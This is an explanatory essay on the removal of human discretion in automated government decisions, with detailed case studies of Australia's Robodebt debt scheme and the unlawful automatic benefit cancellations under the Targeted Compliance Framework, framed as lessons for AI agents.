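# Lessons for AI agents from the removal of human discretion in automated government decisions

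## What discretion is and why governments remove it

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, how large a student grant should be, which driver pays a fine and who has to repay money. Officials once made nearly all of these decisions themselves. Since the 1960s governments have passed many of them to automated decision systems, which are software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person. In doing so, they have often reduced or removed staff's freedom to look into a case and treat it differently from the next one. Some of these systems went badly wrong, and royal commissions, ombudsmen, parliaments and courts have since examined why. Their findings are useful again because governments can now give the same work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps,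 choosing its own actions and using tools such as databases, forms and messages. Unlike the older software, it can exercise a kind of judgement.

### Discretion, facts and interpretation

Discretion is the authority to choose between lawful outcomes in a case. Statutes usually mark it with the word "may", as in "the agency may suspend the payment", whereas "must" would create a duty. A caseworker (an official or contracted assessor who handles individual cases) has discretion over a payment if the law allows both suspending and continuing it.

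In *The Discretion of the Judge*, the English judge Bingham noted that his colleagues used the word "discretion" in several senses, and he proposed a narrow one. Judges first find the facts and then rule on the law, and on Bingham's account they have no discretion at either stage. They exercise it only when they must choose between orders, penalties or remedies by asking what is fair in the particular case. A judge finding facts works like a historian, weighing conflicting evidence to decide what happened, and Bingham thought it would be libellous to say that a historian exercises discretion in doing so.

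Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, draws the line differently and treats fact-finding as partly discretionary, because somebody has to decide which evidence to hear and whom to believe, and because higher courts seldom gather the evidence again. Schneider also uses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between strong and weak discretion. In the strong sense, the law leaves an official free to decide either way. One of the weak senses covers standards that nobody can apply mechanically, such as "reasonable care". Schneider places the interpretation of such vague terms between fact and law.

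The narrow sense of "discretion" is more useful for automated government. A claimant earned a definite amount, so an agency that abolishes the caseworker's enquiry into earnings will get more of the amounts wrong. Calling that enquiry "discretion" makes it seem that the agency has removed only some latitude. The distinction also matters on appeal. A reviewer can correct a false finding of fact, but under a principle of Lord Diplock's that Bingham quotes, an appeal court should not overturn a balancing decision merely because its members would have decided the other way.

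### Four tasks in one missed appointment

Suppose Dana receives unemployment benefit and must attend a monthly appointment. If she misses one without a reasonable excuse, the agency may stop a week's payment. On Tuesday the office computer shows that she missed her appointment.

The caseworker starts by investigating. The computer entry shows only that nobody checked Dana in, and the receptionist could have forgotten to record her. So the caseworker phones, and learns that Dana's bus broke down and that she had a working phone but did not ring the office until the next day. The caseworker must then decide whether this is a reasonable excuse. The statute doesn't list excuses, so the caseworker interprets the phrase by thinking about what the rule is for, and concludes that Dana should have rung that day. Dana has therefore broken the rule, and the caseworker has a choice of outcome only at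 this point. The caseworker can lawfully stop the payment, send a warning or book another appointment, and sends a warning because Dana has attended every month for a year.

A harsher version of Dana's case shows when a caseworker might need to make an exception. Suppose this is her third missed appointment, and after a third the agency *must* stop the payment, so the caseworker has no choice under the ordinary rule. But losing a week's payment would leave Dana short of rent on the day her landlord can evict her. Some statutes contain a hardship clause, which lets the caseworker depart from the ordinary rule when its result would be plainly wrong.

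An agency can remove any of these tasks and keep the others. Without investigation, the agency treats the check-in entry as fact. Without interpretation, a drop-down list of accepted excuses replaces "reasonable", and a broken-down bus counts only if it is on the list. If nobody chooses the outcome, every breach costs a week's money, even the first in a year. If nobody can make an exception, Dana loses her home because a bus broke down. Only choosing the outcome and making exceptions are discretion as defined above, though in everyday talk "removing discretion" covers all four tasks.

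### From the front desk to the system designer

Junior officials exercise most of the discretion in government, and *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) argues that they make public policy by doing so. Street-level bureaucrats are the teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. In Lipsky's view, policy takes shape "in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers" as much as in legislatures. Caseloads are too large for individual attention, so workers invent shortcuts and sort people into types, and together these shortcuts become the policy the public receives.

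More rules do not reliably change this. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were so long and so often revised that staff could enforce them only selectively. Staff may also evade strict rules. American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they needed tests before a planned admission, but few patients on the pre-admission list were ever admitted. Lipsky inferred that doctors were using the list to treat people they never expected to admit. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, one hospital's list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme.

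Lipsky thought discretion would survive in street-level jobs because many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, and because people want officials to respond to the human side of a case. A third reason is that discretion supports workers' self-respect and clients' faith that somebody can solve their problem. Daly (2020), in *The Inevitability of Discretion and Judgement in Front-Line Decision-Making*, reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective, arguing that no legislative text is ever fully clear and that senior officials are bad at directing their subordinates. But Lipsky also wrote that workers at their worst give in to favouritism and stereotyping, and that reformers keep alternating between limiting discretion to make decisions impartial and restoring it to make them compassionate.

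The American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis had already proposed a way to manage that tension in his 1969 book *Discretionary Justice*. Davis wanted agencies to eliminate discretion they did not need, and to confine, structure and check the rest. The sociologist Reiss (1970), in a review also titled *Discretionary Justice*, spelled out the main instruments, which were rules to confine discretion, openness to structure it, and supervision and review to check it. In Dana's case, a rule might cap the penalty at one week's money, the agency might publish the factors its caseworkers weigh and make them give reasons, and a senior officer might review each suspension. Davis wanted the best amount of control for each power, which is often less than the maximum. Remington, in another review titled *Discretionary Justice*, valued the book above all for its attention to the police, welfare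 offices and prisons, which court hearings hardly reached and where Davis thought the usual quality of justice was low.

Reiss criticized Davis for not explaining how to find the best amount of control, and for offering no before-and-after evidence that any of the proposals reduced injustice. Davis also assumed that decision-makers "seldom err in the direction of excessive rigidity when individualization is needed". Reiss objected that this was an empirical question, and that rules can produce injustice too. Whether or not human officials make this error, software does apply rules too rigidly when cases need individual treatment.

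*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how automation reduced officials' discretion at the Dutch student grants office over several decades. At first, officials judged each applicant's talent and need, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. In the mid-1960s the office began using computers to store data and print letters. Automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 statute then specified the whole assessment in detail. Staff typed in forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996, as students began to enter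 their own data, the office moved towards what they call a system-level bureaucracy, in which nobody handles routine cases and the remaining staff design and link systems, manage production, or deal with questions and objections.

Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a reprimand, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system that replaced this, cameras record the car, a central agency sends a fixed fine, and the law no longer permits a reduction for a missing sign.

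Somebody still has to decide how to turn a vague term into code, which definition of income to use and which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts have become the new street-level bureaucrats. They make their choices once, for everybody, and never meet a claimant. The designers of the student grants system translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Much of this work is interpretation, but some of it is discretion in the strict sense, because a designer who programs every "may" as a "must" has chosen the outcome of every future case. Until somebody notices, a designer's misreading of a rule harms everyone the system covers, rather than only the people in one caseworker's caseload.

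A follow-up paper, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), shows that this had become ordinary administration. In 2014 software decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit cases, and it settled about 90 per cent of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Years of additions had left the code of both systems so tangled that even the agencies' own IT experts could not separate out the decision rules. The paper also cites earlier Dutch research which found that staff in such agencies keep some freedom of interpretation, though the technology hides it. Discretion therefore usually moves to the systems' designers, but not always.

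### The case for removing discretion

The best argument for automation is how officials used their discretion. One head of the Dutch grants department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anybody who could afford a car could afford an education. Bovens and Zouridis point out that an automated system does not see how a student arrives. Women received smaller grants than men on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. These anecdotes show what equal treatment is meant to prevent, but finding out how much human decision-makers differ requires measurement.

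Leniency has the same defect. Davis held that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". Caseworkers who can waive Dana's penalty can also choose to waive penalties mainly for people who remind them of themselves. Discretion can also favour well-prepared applicants. In 2021 the Australian agency that funds disability support proposed to replace caseworkers' evaluations with scores from standard assessment tools. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) records that one stated aim was fairness between applicants who had a good set of recent medical reports and those who did not. The agency shelved the plan that July.

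Another argument for removing discretion is democratic, since voters elect legislators and can remove them, but do not elect benefits officers. Schneider adds that people who write rules usually have more time and better information than people who decide cases. The sociologist Max Weber treated obedience to impersonal rules as central to the legitimacy of bureaucracy. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes Weber's ideal civil servant as one who carries out an order as if it matched his own convictions. Software comes closer to that ideal than any person, provided its designers have translated the law correctly.

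Governments also remove discretion to save time and money. A system that settles nine in ten tax returns leaves staff free to work on the rest. The declared aims of the Australian disability plan included lower staffing costs and shorter processing times. The plan would also have matched each person to one of 400 template funding packages. A finance ministry can forecast spending far more easily from 400 templates than from the separate judgements of thousands of caseworkers. Claimants benefit too, because they can work out in advance what they will get.

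Lipsky's caseworkers were too busy to spend an afternoon on Dana's case, though defenders of discretion tend to picture a patient official who could. Software should therefore be compared with an overloaded person taking shortcuts. Partial automation may be worse than full automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported them completely, and that most errors came from incomplete support, because staff relied on the system too heavily.

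The strength of these arguments for removing discretion depends on the kind of law and the kind of task. Bovens and Zouridis note that automation suits if/then rules but not rules that list interests for an official to weigh. A system can easily apply a rule about whether a child has turned six, but deciding whether someone has a "reasonable excuse" requires weighing. A system that treats unlike cases alike there is arbitrary because it is rigid, a fault that Bovens and Zouridis discuss alongside the older arbitrariness of officials acting on whim. There is also less evidence that officials abuse their discretion than the anecdotes suggest. Schneider describes a study of Massachusetts judges who had to decide whether minors could have an abortion without parental consent. Many of the judges presumably opposed abortion, yet they almost never refused. Finally, the arguments from equality and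 legitimacy are about choosing outcomes and making exceptions. They don't justify an agency in no longer checking its facts, because it can treat two people in the same position equally only if it knows what position they are in.

### Rules, scores and agents

"Automation" covers three different technologies. A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote in advance and does not learn from data. Dutch child benefit runs on one, and Zouridis and colleagues class its algorithms as conventional calculation. Statistical scoring uses past cases to estimate how likely something is for people who share certain characteristics. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses logistic regression, a formula that weights such characteristics, to predict who will stay unemployed for long. A Flemish tool makes the same prediction with machine learning, and according to *The Automated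 Welfare State* it was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly label job seekers born abroad as high-risk. AI agents, unlike the other two, work out their own next step, so an agent in Dana's case could decide to phone her before doing anything else. Schmitz and Bryson similarly contrast earlier government software, which was strictly rule-based, with newer AI products that are general-purpose and increasingly agentic. Most of the systems that inquiries have examined were rule-based, including Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged annual income.

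## Removing the investigation of facts: Robodebt

Robodebt was a debt recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The department, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, compared the earnings recipients had declared with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the department estimated the person's fortnightly earnings from the employer's total and demanded money back. The scheme mainly removed investigation, one of the four caseworker tasks, so it took away little discretion in the strict sense.

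This section draws mostly on the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that had access to thousands of internal documents.

### How officers checked earnings before 2015

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Under the Social Security Act 1991, someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can get support for it, however much they earned earlier in the year. But employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker and over what period, and they could give the period as the whole financial year. So when the tax office's figure was higher than the income a person had declared, the person might have under-reported, or the employer might have been vague about dates.

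Before Robodebt, officers followed up these discrepancies by hand. According to the Royal Commission, they reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen because the discrepancy was large and an overpayment was likely. A compliance officer read the file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more exact payment details. The department might raise a debt only after that. Officers sometimes averaged a sum over several fortnights, but only in limited circumstances, and often because the recipient agreed that the average matched their real earnings.

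The Commission identified five changes under Robodebt. The department treated the employer's total as its main evidence of earnings, and could raise a debt on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. Officers stopped making enquiries, and recipients had to disprove the figure themselves. Software averaged the total automatically whenever a recipient did not supply better information. The whole process was meant to run online with as few staff as possible. Finally, the department went back about five years instead of reviewing one year at a time.

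Robodebt began with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years that suggested possible overpayments. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme itself. The Commission judged that removing compliance officers was critical to those savings. It also doubted that people owed that much, because a discrepancy was not necessarily an overpayment and the 20,000 files that officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the debt.

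### From data match to debt collector

The department released the online version, called the Online Compliance Intervention, to a small group in July 2016 and to everyone that September. Mia, an invented example of a claimant, earned $2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. She then lost the job and spent the other 13 on unemployment benefit. She correctly declared no income while on benefit.

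Mia's employer has reported $26,000 and given the whole year as the period of employment, so the software finds a discrepancy. The department writes to her at the last address it has, or through her government online account, and tells her to confirm or correct the employer's figure online. The letter has no telephone number for the compliance staff. The Commission found that the department's designers had left it out to force people to respond online, and that compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website.

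If Mia logs on, she sees the employer's name, the amount and the dates. She did earn $26,000 there that year, so she may well confirm the amount. The website does not warn her that if she does, the software will average her pay across the whole year. If she disagrees with the figure, she has to supply details of her pay, possibly from five years ago. If she has moved house and never sees the letter, the software averages her pay anyway.

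To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the first $150 of earnings in a fortnight does not affect Mia's benefit and that every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. (The real thresholds varied with the payment.) The calculation then goes like this:

- Total pay: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000
- Averaged pay: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: 50% × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 a fortnight
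- False debt: 13 × $425 = $5,525
- Penalty: 10% × $5,525 = $552.50

The department now demands $6,077.50 from Mia, who owes nothing. If she is still receiving benefits, it deducts the money from her payments. If she isn't, she has to enter a repayment arrangement, and if she doesn't respond, the department can hand the debt to a collector and take her tax refund. Some people first heard of their debt when a collector contacted them.

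Averaging went wrong here because it moved half of Mia's wages from the months when she was working to the months when she was on benefit. If the employer had given the correct dates, averaging would have put $2,000 into each working fortnight and nothing into the others, so there would have been no debt. It would also have been accurate if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared, and getting that evidence requires an investigation.

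Many welfare recipients do not have steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, The Conversation). A student who works full-time over the summer and then studies is in much the same position as Mia.

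By law, the department could charge the 10 per cent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee", only if it also found that the person had failed to report a change in income. Nobody made that finding, and Mia had reported her income correctly. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had thought about the legal grounds for the charge.

### Who had to prove what

Robodebt required recipients to find evidence that they did not owe a debt, whereas previously the department had to find evidence that they did. A Senate committee that examined the scheme in 2017 wrote that the department had largely outsourced income checks to recipients (Parliament of Australia, *Data matching*).

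Recipients were badly placed to contest their debts. When the scheme began, Centrelink's website told people to keep their payslips for six months, yet the letters asked about work from up to five years earlier. Some former employers had gone out of business and others were unhelpful. Some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount, so people could not find the mistake even when they were sure there was one. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) concluded that many people could not effectively contest their debts.

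The department could obtain the same evidence far more easily, because it still had the legal power to question employers. In one of the court cases that ended the scheme, Victoria Legal Aid told the court that the department used this power only after the applicant sued.

### The numbers

Pilots in 2015 had already shown that many people would not answer the letters. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* describes a departmental brief on a pilot of 1,000 people, in which 58 per cent of those who received a debt letter did not respond. Jason Ryman, then a director in the compliance branch, wrote in an email that the thinking was that these people were "satisfied with the information in the letter". The Commission's explanations are much more plausible. Many of the people had left benefits years before and had moved or stopped checking their accounts, and others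 did not understand what the department wanted from them.

The limited release of the online system had reached around 1,000 recipients when it ended. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, starting about as many cases each week as officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online system. Averaging, which was used only in limited circumstances under the old process, had become the usual way of deciding a case.

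Totals for the whole scheme differ slightly between sources. The Commission reported that the government repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion in total. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement, wrote that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million of that. The amounts repaid or recovered should not be added to the debt totals, because the money people paid was part of those debts.

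The refunds did not compensate anyone for the harm. In 2021 the court approved a first class action settlement, which added about $112 million. After the Commission made thousands of new documents public, two members of the class action sought to reopen that settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more: $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million to run the payments and up to $13.5 million in legal costs. Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had hoped for.

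People whose money the government took without a valid debt can choose a flat $1,750 without proving any loss. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

### What staff warned about

Staff who knew how earnings worked saw the problem early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing. In the podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt*, compliance officer Colleen Taylor recalls managers briefing officers on the plan in 2015. Her colleagues asked how averaging could possibly work, since "everything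 we did was to avoid that as much as possible". The managers also told officers to stop looking through the files the department already held on recipients. Taylor also raised concerns in 2016, and The Canberra Times lists her among the public servants who told the Commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

Luke Baker was an authorised review officer, an official who rechecks decisions that recipients challenge. Before Robodebt, the debt team sent him an explanation of each debt. Under Robodebt that explanation was missing, and he told the Commission that the way the debts arose "seemed bizarre or magical". Bannister reports in *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that staff who raised concerns heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended.

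Other staff made anonymous submissions. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) quotes some who said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These accounts are weaker evidence than Taylor's and Baker's, because they are anonymous and date from after the scheme had become notorious. But they fit the written advice that senior officials had. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

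Managers had reasons not to listen. Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, told the Commission that by about September 2016 she knew the department was averaging the incomes of more people than it had intended. The New Daily's *Top staff 'resistant' to Robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports a senior official's evidence that budget targets hindered an overhaul. An officer who reported that averaging produced false debts was therefore also reporting that the promised savings did not exist.

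The Commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes, that managers have a process for responding to staff feedback, and that senior executives spend time in frontline jobs. The last might have made the most difference. Consultation alone would not have helped much in 2015, because officers had already explained the flaw to their managers at the first briefing.

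### Did removing the human element cause the harm?

The Commission wrote that the scheme's early automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". This could mean that the department should have had a person in the process, or that somebody should have been investigating the facts. The evidence supports the second reading much better.

Robodebt produced false debts even when staff were involved. In 2015, before the online system existed, the department ran a manual version, which the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an official summary of the inquiry, counts as part of the scheme. Staff handled the cases, but if a recipient did not respond, they still raised a debt using the employer's unconfirmed figure. An officer following that procedure could have charged Mia the same $5,525 as the software did. When the online system later proved a failure,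 the department had to hire many temporary workers to deal with enquiries, but it kept averaging incomes until November 2019.

Averaging was also unlawful whether a person or a computer did the calculation, and senior people had plenty of opportunity to use their judgement about this before any software ran. In February 2015 officials told the ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department's way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official, Mark Withnell, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and that another, Serena Wilson, did so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four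 others of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

The categories in the 2026 settlement help separate the harm caused by averaging from the harm caused by ending investigation. One group consists of people who turned out to owe at least as much as the department had taken when it later recalculated their debts from proper evidence. A careful officer would probably have found an overpayment in these cases too. The government wronged this group by claiming the money on a basis the law did not allow.

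Another group answered the letters with their own income details, and the department calculated their debts from those details instead of an average. These people never had an unlawful debt, and they receive nothing from the settlement. They still had to establish what they had earned, sometimes years before, which had been a compliance officer's job. Removing investigation caused all of this burden, which would have been just as heavy if averaging had been legal.

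For people like Mia, a false debt required both averaging and the department's refusal to investigate. Suppose the department had stopped averaging but still refused to investigate. When Mia didn't answer her letter, it would have had a discrepancy but no evidence of what she earned in any fortnight, so it could not have raised a debt. If it had instead kept averaging as a last resort but investigated first, one call to the warehouse would have established when she left, and it would not have needed to average. Since either change would have prevented her false debt, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the debt each cause produced.

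The two causes were also connected. A law that bases benefits on actual fortnightly income requires somebody to find out what that income was. Averaging let the department skip this step. Without averaging, sending letters to hundreds of thousands of people would have produced far fewer debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office noticed part of this at the time. Its *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* said that the method of calculating debts had not changed, but that the department had changed its approach to fact-finding and the quality of information it was prepared to base decisions on. The office still considered the debts accurate on the information available, a view that became untenable after the Solicitor-General's advice.

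The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry found that about 20 per cent of people who received a first letter owed nothing once they had supplied more information, and The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reports that this was consistent with the earlier manual process. The unchanged rate is, if anything, a sign that many false debts were getting through, rather than evidence that the software was as accurate as officers. The old process had started with the strongest cases, and Robodebt took in hundreds of thousands of weaker ones, so an equally careful process should have cleared a larger share than before. But under Robodebt, people could clear themselves only by replying with evidence, and those who never replied stayed among the other 80 per cent, however wrong their debts were.

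Nobody can say exactly how many of the debts were false. The government cancelled income-averaged debts in bulk, including those of people who had been overpaid, so the $1.763 billion total covers unlawful debts, not just false ones.

Automation itself did make some things worse. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same wages twice, an error that an officer reading the file might well have noticed. The Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because it could do nothing outside its coded rules until somebody rewrote them.

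The larger effect was to remove a limit on scale. Officers had to read each file, phone the recipient and write to an employer, which had kept the whole operation to about 20,000 files a year. A bad instruction to those officers would have harmed thousands of people before it was discovered. Software applied the same instruction to 20,000 people every week, and the department took three more years to withdraw it, despite repeated tribunal rulings against averaging.

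## When the law grants a choice and the system does not: Australian job seekers' payments

Since July 2018, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for unemployed people who break the conditions of their benefits. Officials still rang people to ask why they had missed an appointment, but they could not then choose the outcome, even though Parliament had given them that choice. The framework is a clearer test of discretion in the strict sense than Robodebt, because Robodebt removed the investigation of facts, while the framework left the other caseworker tasks with people.

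### Demerits, zones and penalties

Unemployed Australians on benefits usually have to agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments, which the government calls mutual obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules and for the largely automated IT system that applies them. Employment service providers and Services Australia make most of the decisions about individuals. The providers are contractors that help people find work and record whether they have met their obligations. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits and imposes the financial penalties.

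| Stage | What follows | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green Zone: a missed obligation with no valid reason | A demerit, and a move to the Warning Zone | Provider |
| Warning Zone: third demerit | An interview about whether the person can meet the requirements | Provider |
| Warning Zone: fifth demerit | A capability assessment. People found capable enter the Penalty Zone, and the rest return to the Green Zone with no demerits | Services Australia |
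| Penalty Zone: first failure with no reasonable excuse | Loss of one week's payment | Services Australia |
| Penalty Zone: second failure | Loss of two weeks' payment | Services Australia |
| Penalty Zone: third failure | Cancellation. The person waits four weeks and must apply again | Services Australia |

The framework was meant to reserve financial penalties for a small group who persistently broke the rules. Suspensions, which end with back pay if the person complies, are far more common. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), which DEWR commissioned, reports that about 30 per cent of the 641,000 people with obligations had a payment suspended in the last quarter of 2024. Cancellation is much rarer, but the person permanently loses four weeks' income from a payment that is already below the poverty line.

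### From "must" to "may"

Until 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 required the Secretary of the department to reduce or cancel a person's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. Officers at Services Australia made this decision on the Secretary's behalf. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced the word "must" with "may". Officers still had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse, but if not, they now also had to decide whether a penalty was the right response.

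The explanatory memorandum, a document explaining the bill's purpose to Parliament, gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment with a provider but attends later the same day. If the person had overslept, the officer did not accept that as an excuse, and this was their third failure in the Penalty Zone, the old wording required the officer to cancel the payment. The new wording lets the officer consider whether four weeks without income is an appropriate penalty for arriving a few hours late.

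The software gave officers no opportunity to decide whether to cancel a payment. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025), an officer investigated the job seeker's failure and considered the excuse. If the officer rejected the excuse and recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment immediately, as it had before the amendment. Officers did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate, because nobody had changed their procedures. An officer who thought the penalty excessive could apparently have prevented it only by recording an excuse that the person did not have.

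The Ombudsman found these 985 cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Some reports give a number of people ten times too high. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642, because the Ombudsman's report prints "964" followed by a superscript 2 that refers to a footnote. Another 45 people lost their payments later in 2024, after DEWR had ordered a pause, under a different provision. This was section 42AM, which covers people who do not get back in touch with their provider within four weeks of being told to.

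DEWR's compensation scheme gives a rough idea of how much the missing choice mattered. The department re-examined the cancellations and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an officer had exercised the discretion lawfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that by 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation of $936,124.80 across 651 cases. By the department's own assessment, about two-thirds of the cancellations should not have happened. Its reviewers were working from old records and under public criticism, so they may have been more generous than an officer would have been at the time. Even so, the result suggests that officers would often have decided not to cancel.

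Automation also saved very little work here. The system made about 36 of these cancellations a month, and an officer had already spoken to the person in each case, so asking that officer one more question would have taken almost no extra time.

### How two agencies missed a change of one word

Nobody set out to deprive officers of their new discretion. DEWR had asked for the amendment, and told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that its purpose was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". Officers had sometimes restored a payment straight after cancelling it, once they accepted an excuse, and the department wanted clearer legal support for this. It therefore planned no changes to its processes. But Parliament enacted wording much broader than that purpose. The explanatory memorandum said officers could decline to impose a penalty that would have no practical effect or was "otherwise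 not the appropriate response".

DEWR's policy team knew about the automated process and thought the legal team understood how it worked. The legal team knew that the new wording did not suit automation, but thought the policy team understood what the wording meant. It told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". Because of these assumptions, neither team recognised the mismatch between the software and the wording.

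Services Australia came close to noticing the mismatch between the bill and the system in April 2021. When it saw a draft of the bill, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was not intended to change existing processes and that Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view. The government introduced the bill a month later.

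Both agencies also had quality checks, which missed the error for more than a year. DEWR tested whether new versions of the software followed its business rules, the written instructions from which programmers work. The software did, but the rules were out of date. Services Australia checked whether officers' decisions had support in legislation, but it assumed that automatic cancellation did. Checks like these compare a system with the agency's understanding of the law, so they cannot detect errors in that understanding. The Ombudsman advises agencies to begin testing from the legislation itself and to repeat the tests after every modification. That would probably have exposed the problem, provided that the agencies also retested when the law changed but the code did not.

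Deloitte found the same weakness throughout the system. It examined three incidents that DEWR had called IT defects, which together affected at least 1,326 people, and concluded that in two of them the code had correctly followed its 2018 specification, which misstated the policy. Deloitte also found no evidence that anyone had ever built a capacity for discretionary decisions into the system or later switched one off. Years of hard-coded fixes had made the code so tangled that further changes were likely to cause new errors, and Deloitte could not give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

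External lawyers noticed the problem with section 42AF(2) in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It did not pause cancellations until 4 July, and it did not announce the pause. The Ombudsman said it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it learned of the risk, but that it should certainly have acted once it had the draft advice. By continuing, the department had made job seekers bear the risk that it was wrong. The Ombudsman's criticism seems fair, because a temporary pause would have cost the government only a few weeks' benefit for a few dozen people each month.

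The software was also hard to stop. The 45 late cancellations happened after DEWR paused decisions under section 42AM on 24 September 2024. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes, and Deloitte found that the department had too few controls to stop automated processing that conflicted with a new instruction. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending people letters threatening cancellations it was no longer making.

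Parliament had tried to guard against such problems by requiring DEWR's Secretary, in the same 2022 Act, to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. The department drafted the framework but postponed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, so that it would match a planned government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the Secretary could have made the framework and revised it later. The framework might not have prevented the unlawful cancellations, which began on the day the amendment took effect. But the draft called for quality assurance of technological processes, which could have revealed the error sooner.

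### Bringing officials back

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, examined whether the earlier decisions that put people at risk of cancellation had been fair. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported against people in the Penalty Zone. It rejected 27 per cent of them after talking to the person by phone. The most common reasons were that a medical condition had prevented the person from complying, or that the person had confused the requirement with another, for instance by turning up on the wrong day. These calls show the value of the investigation and interpretation that officers still carried out, but not how well officers would have used the further choice that the law gave them.

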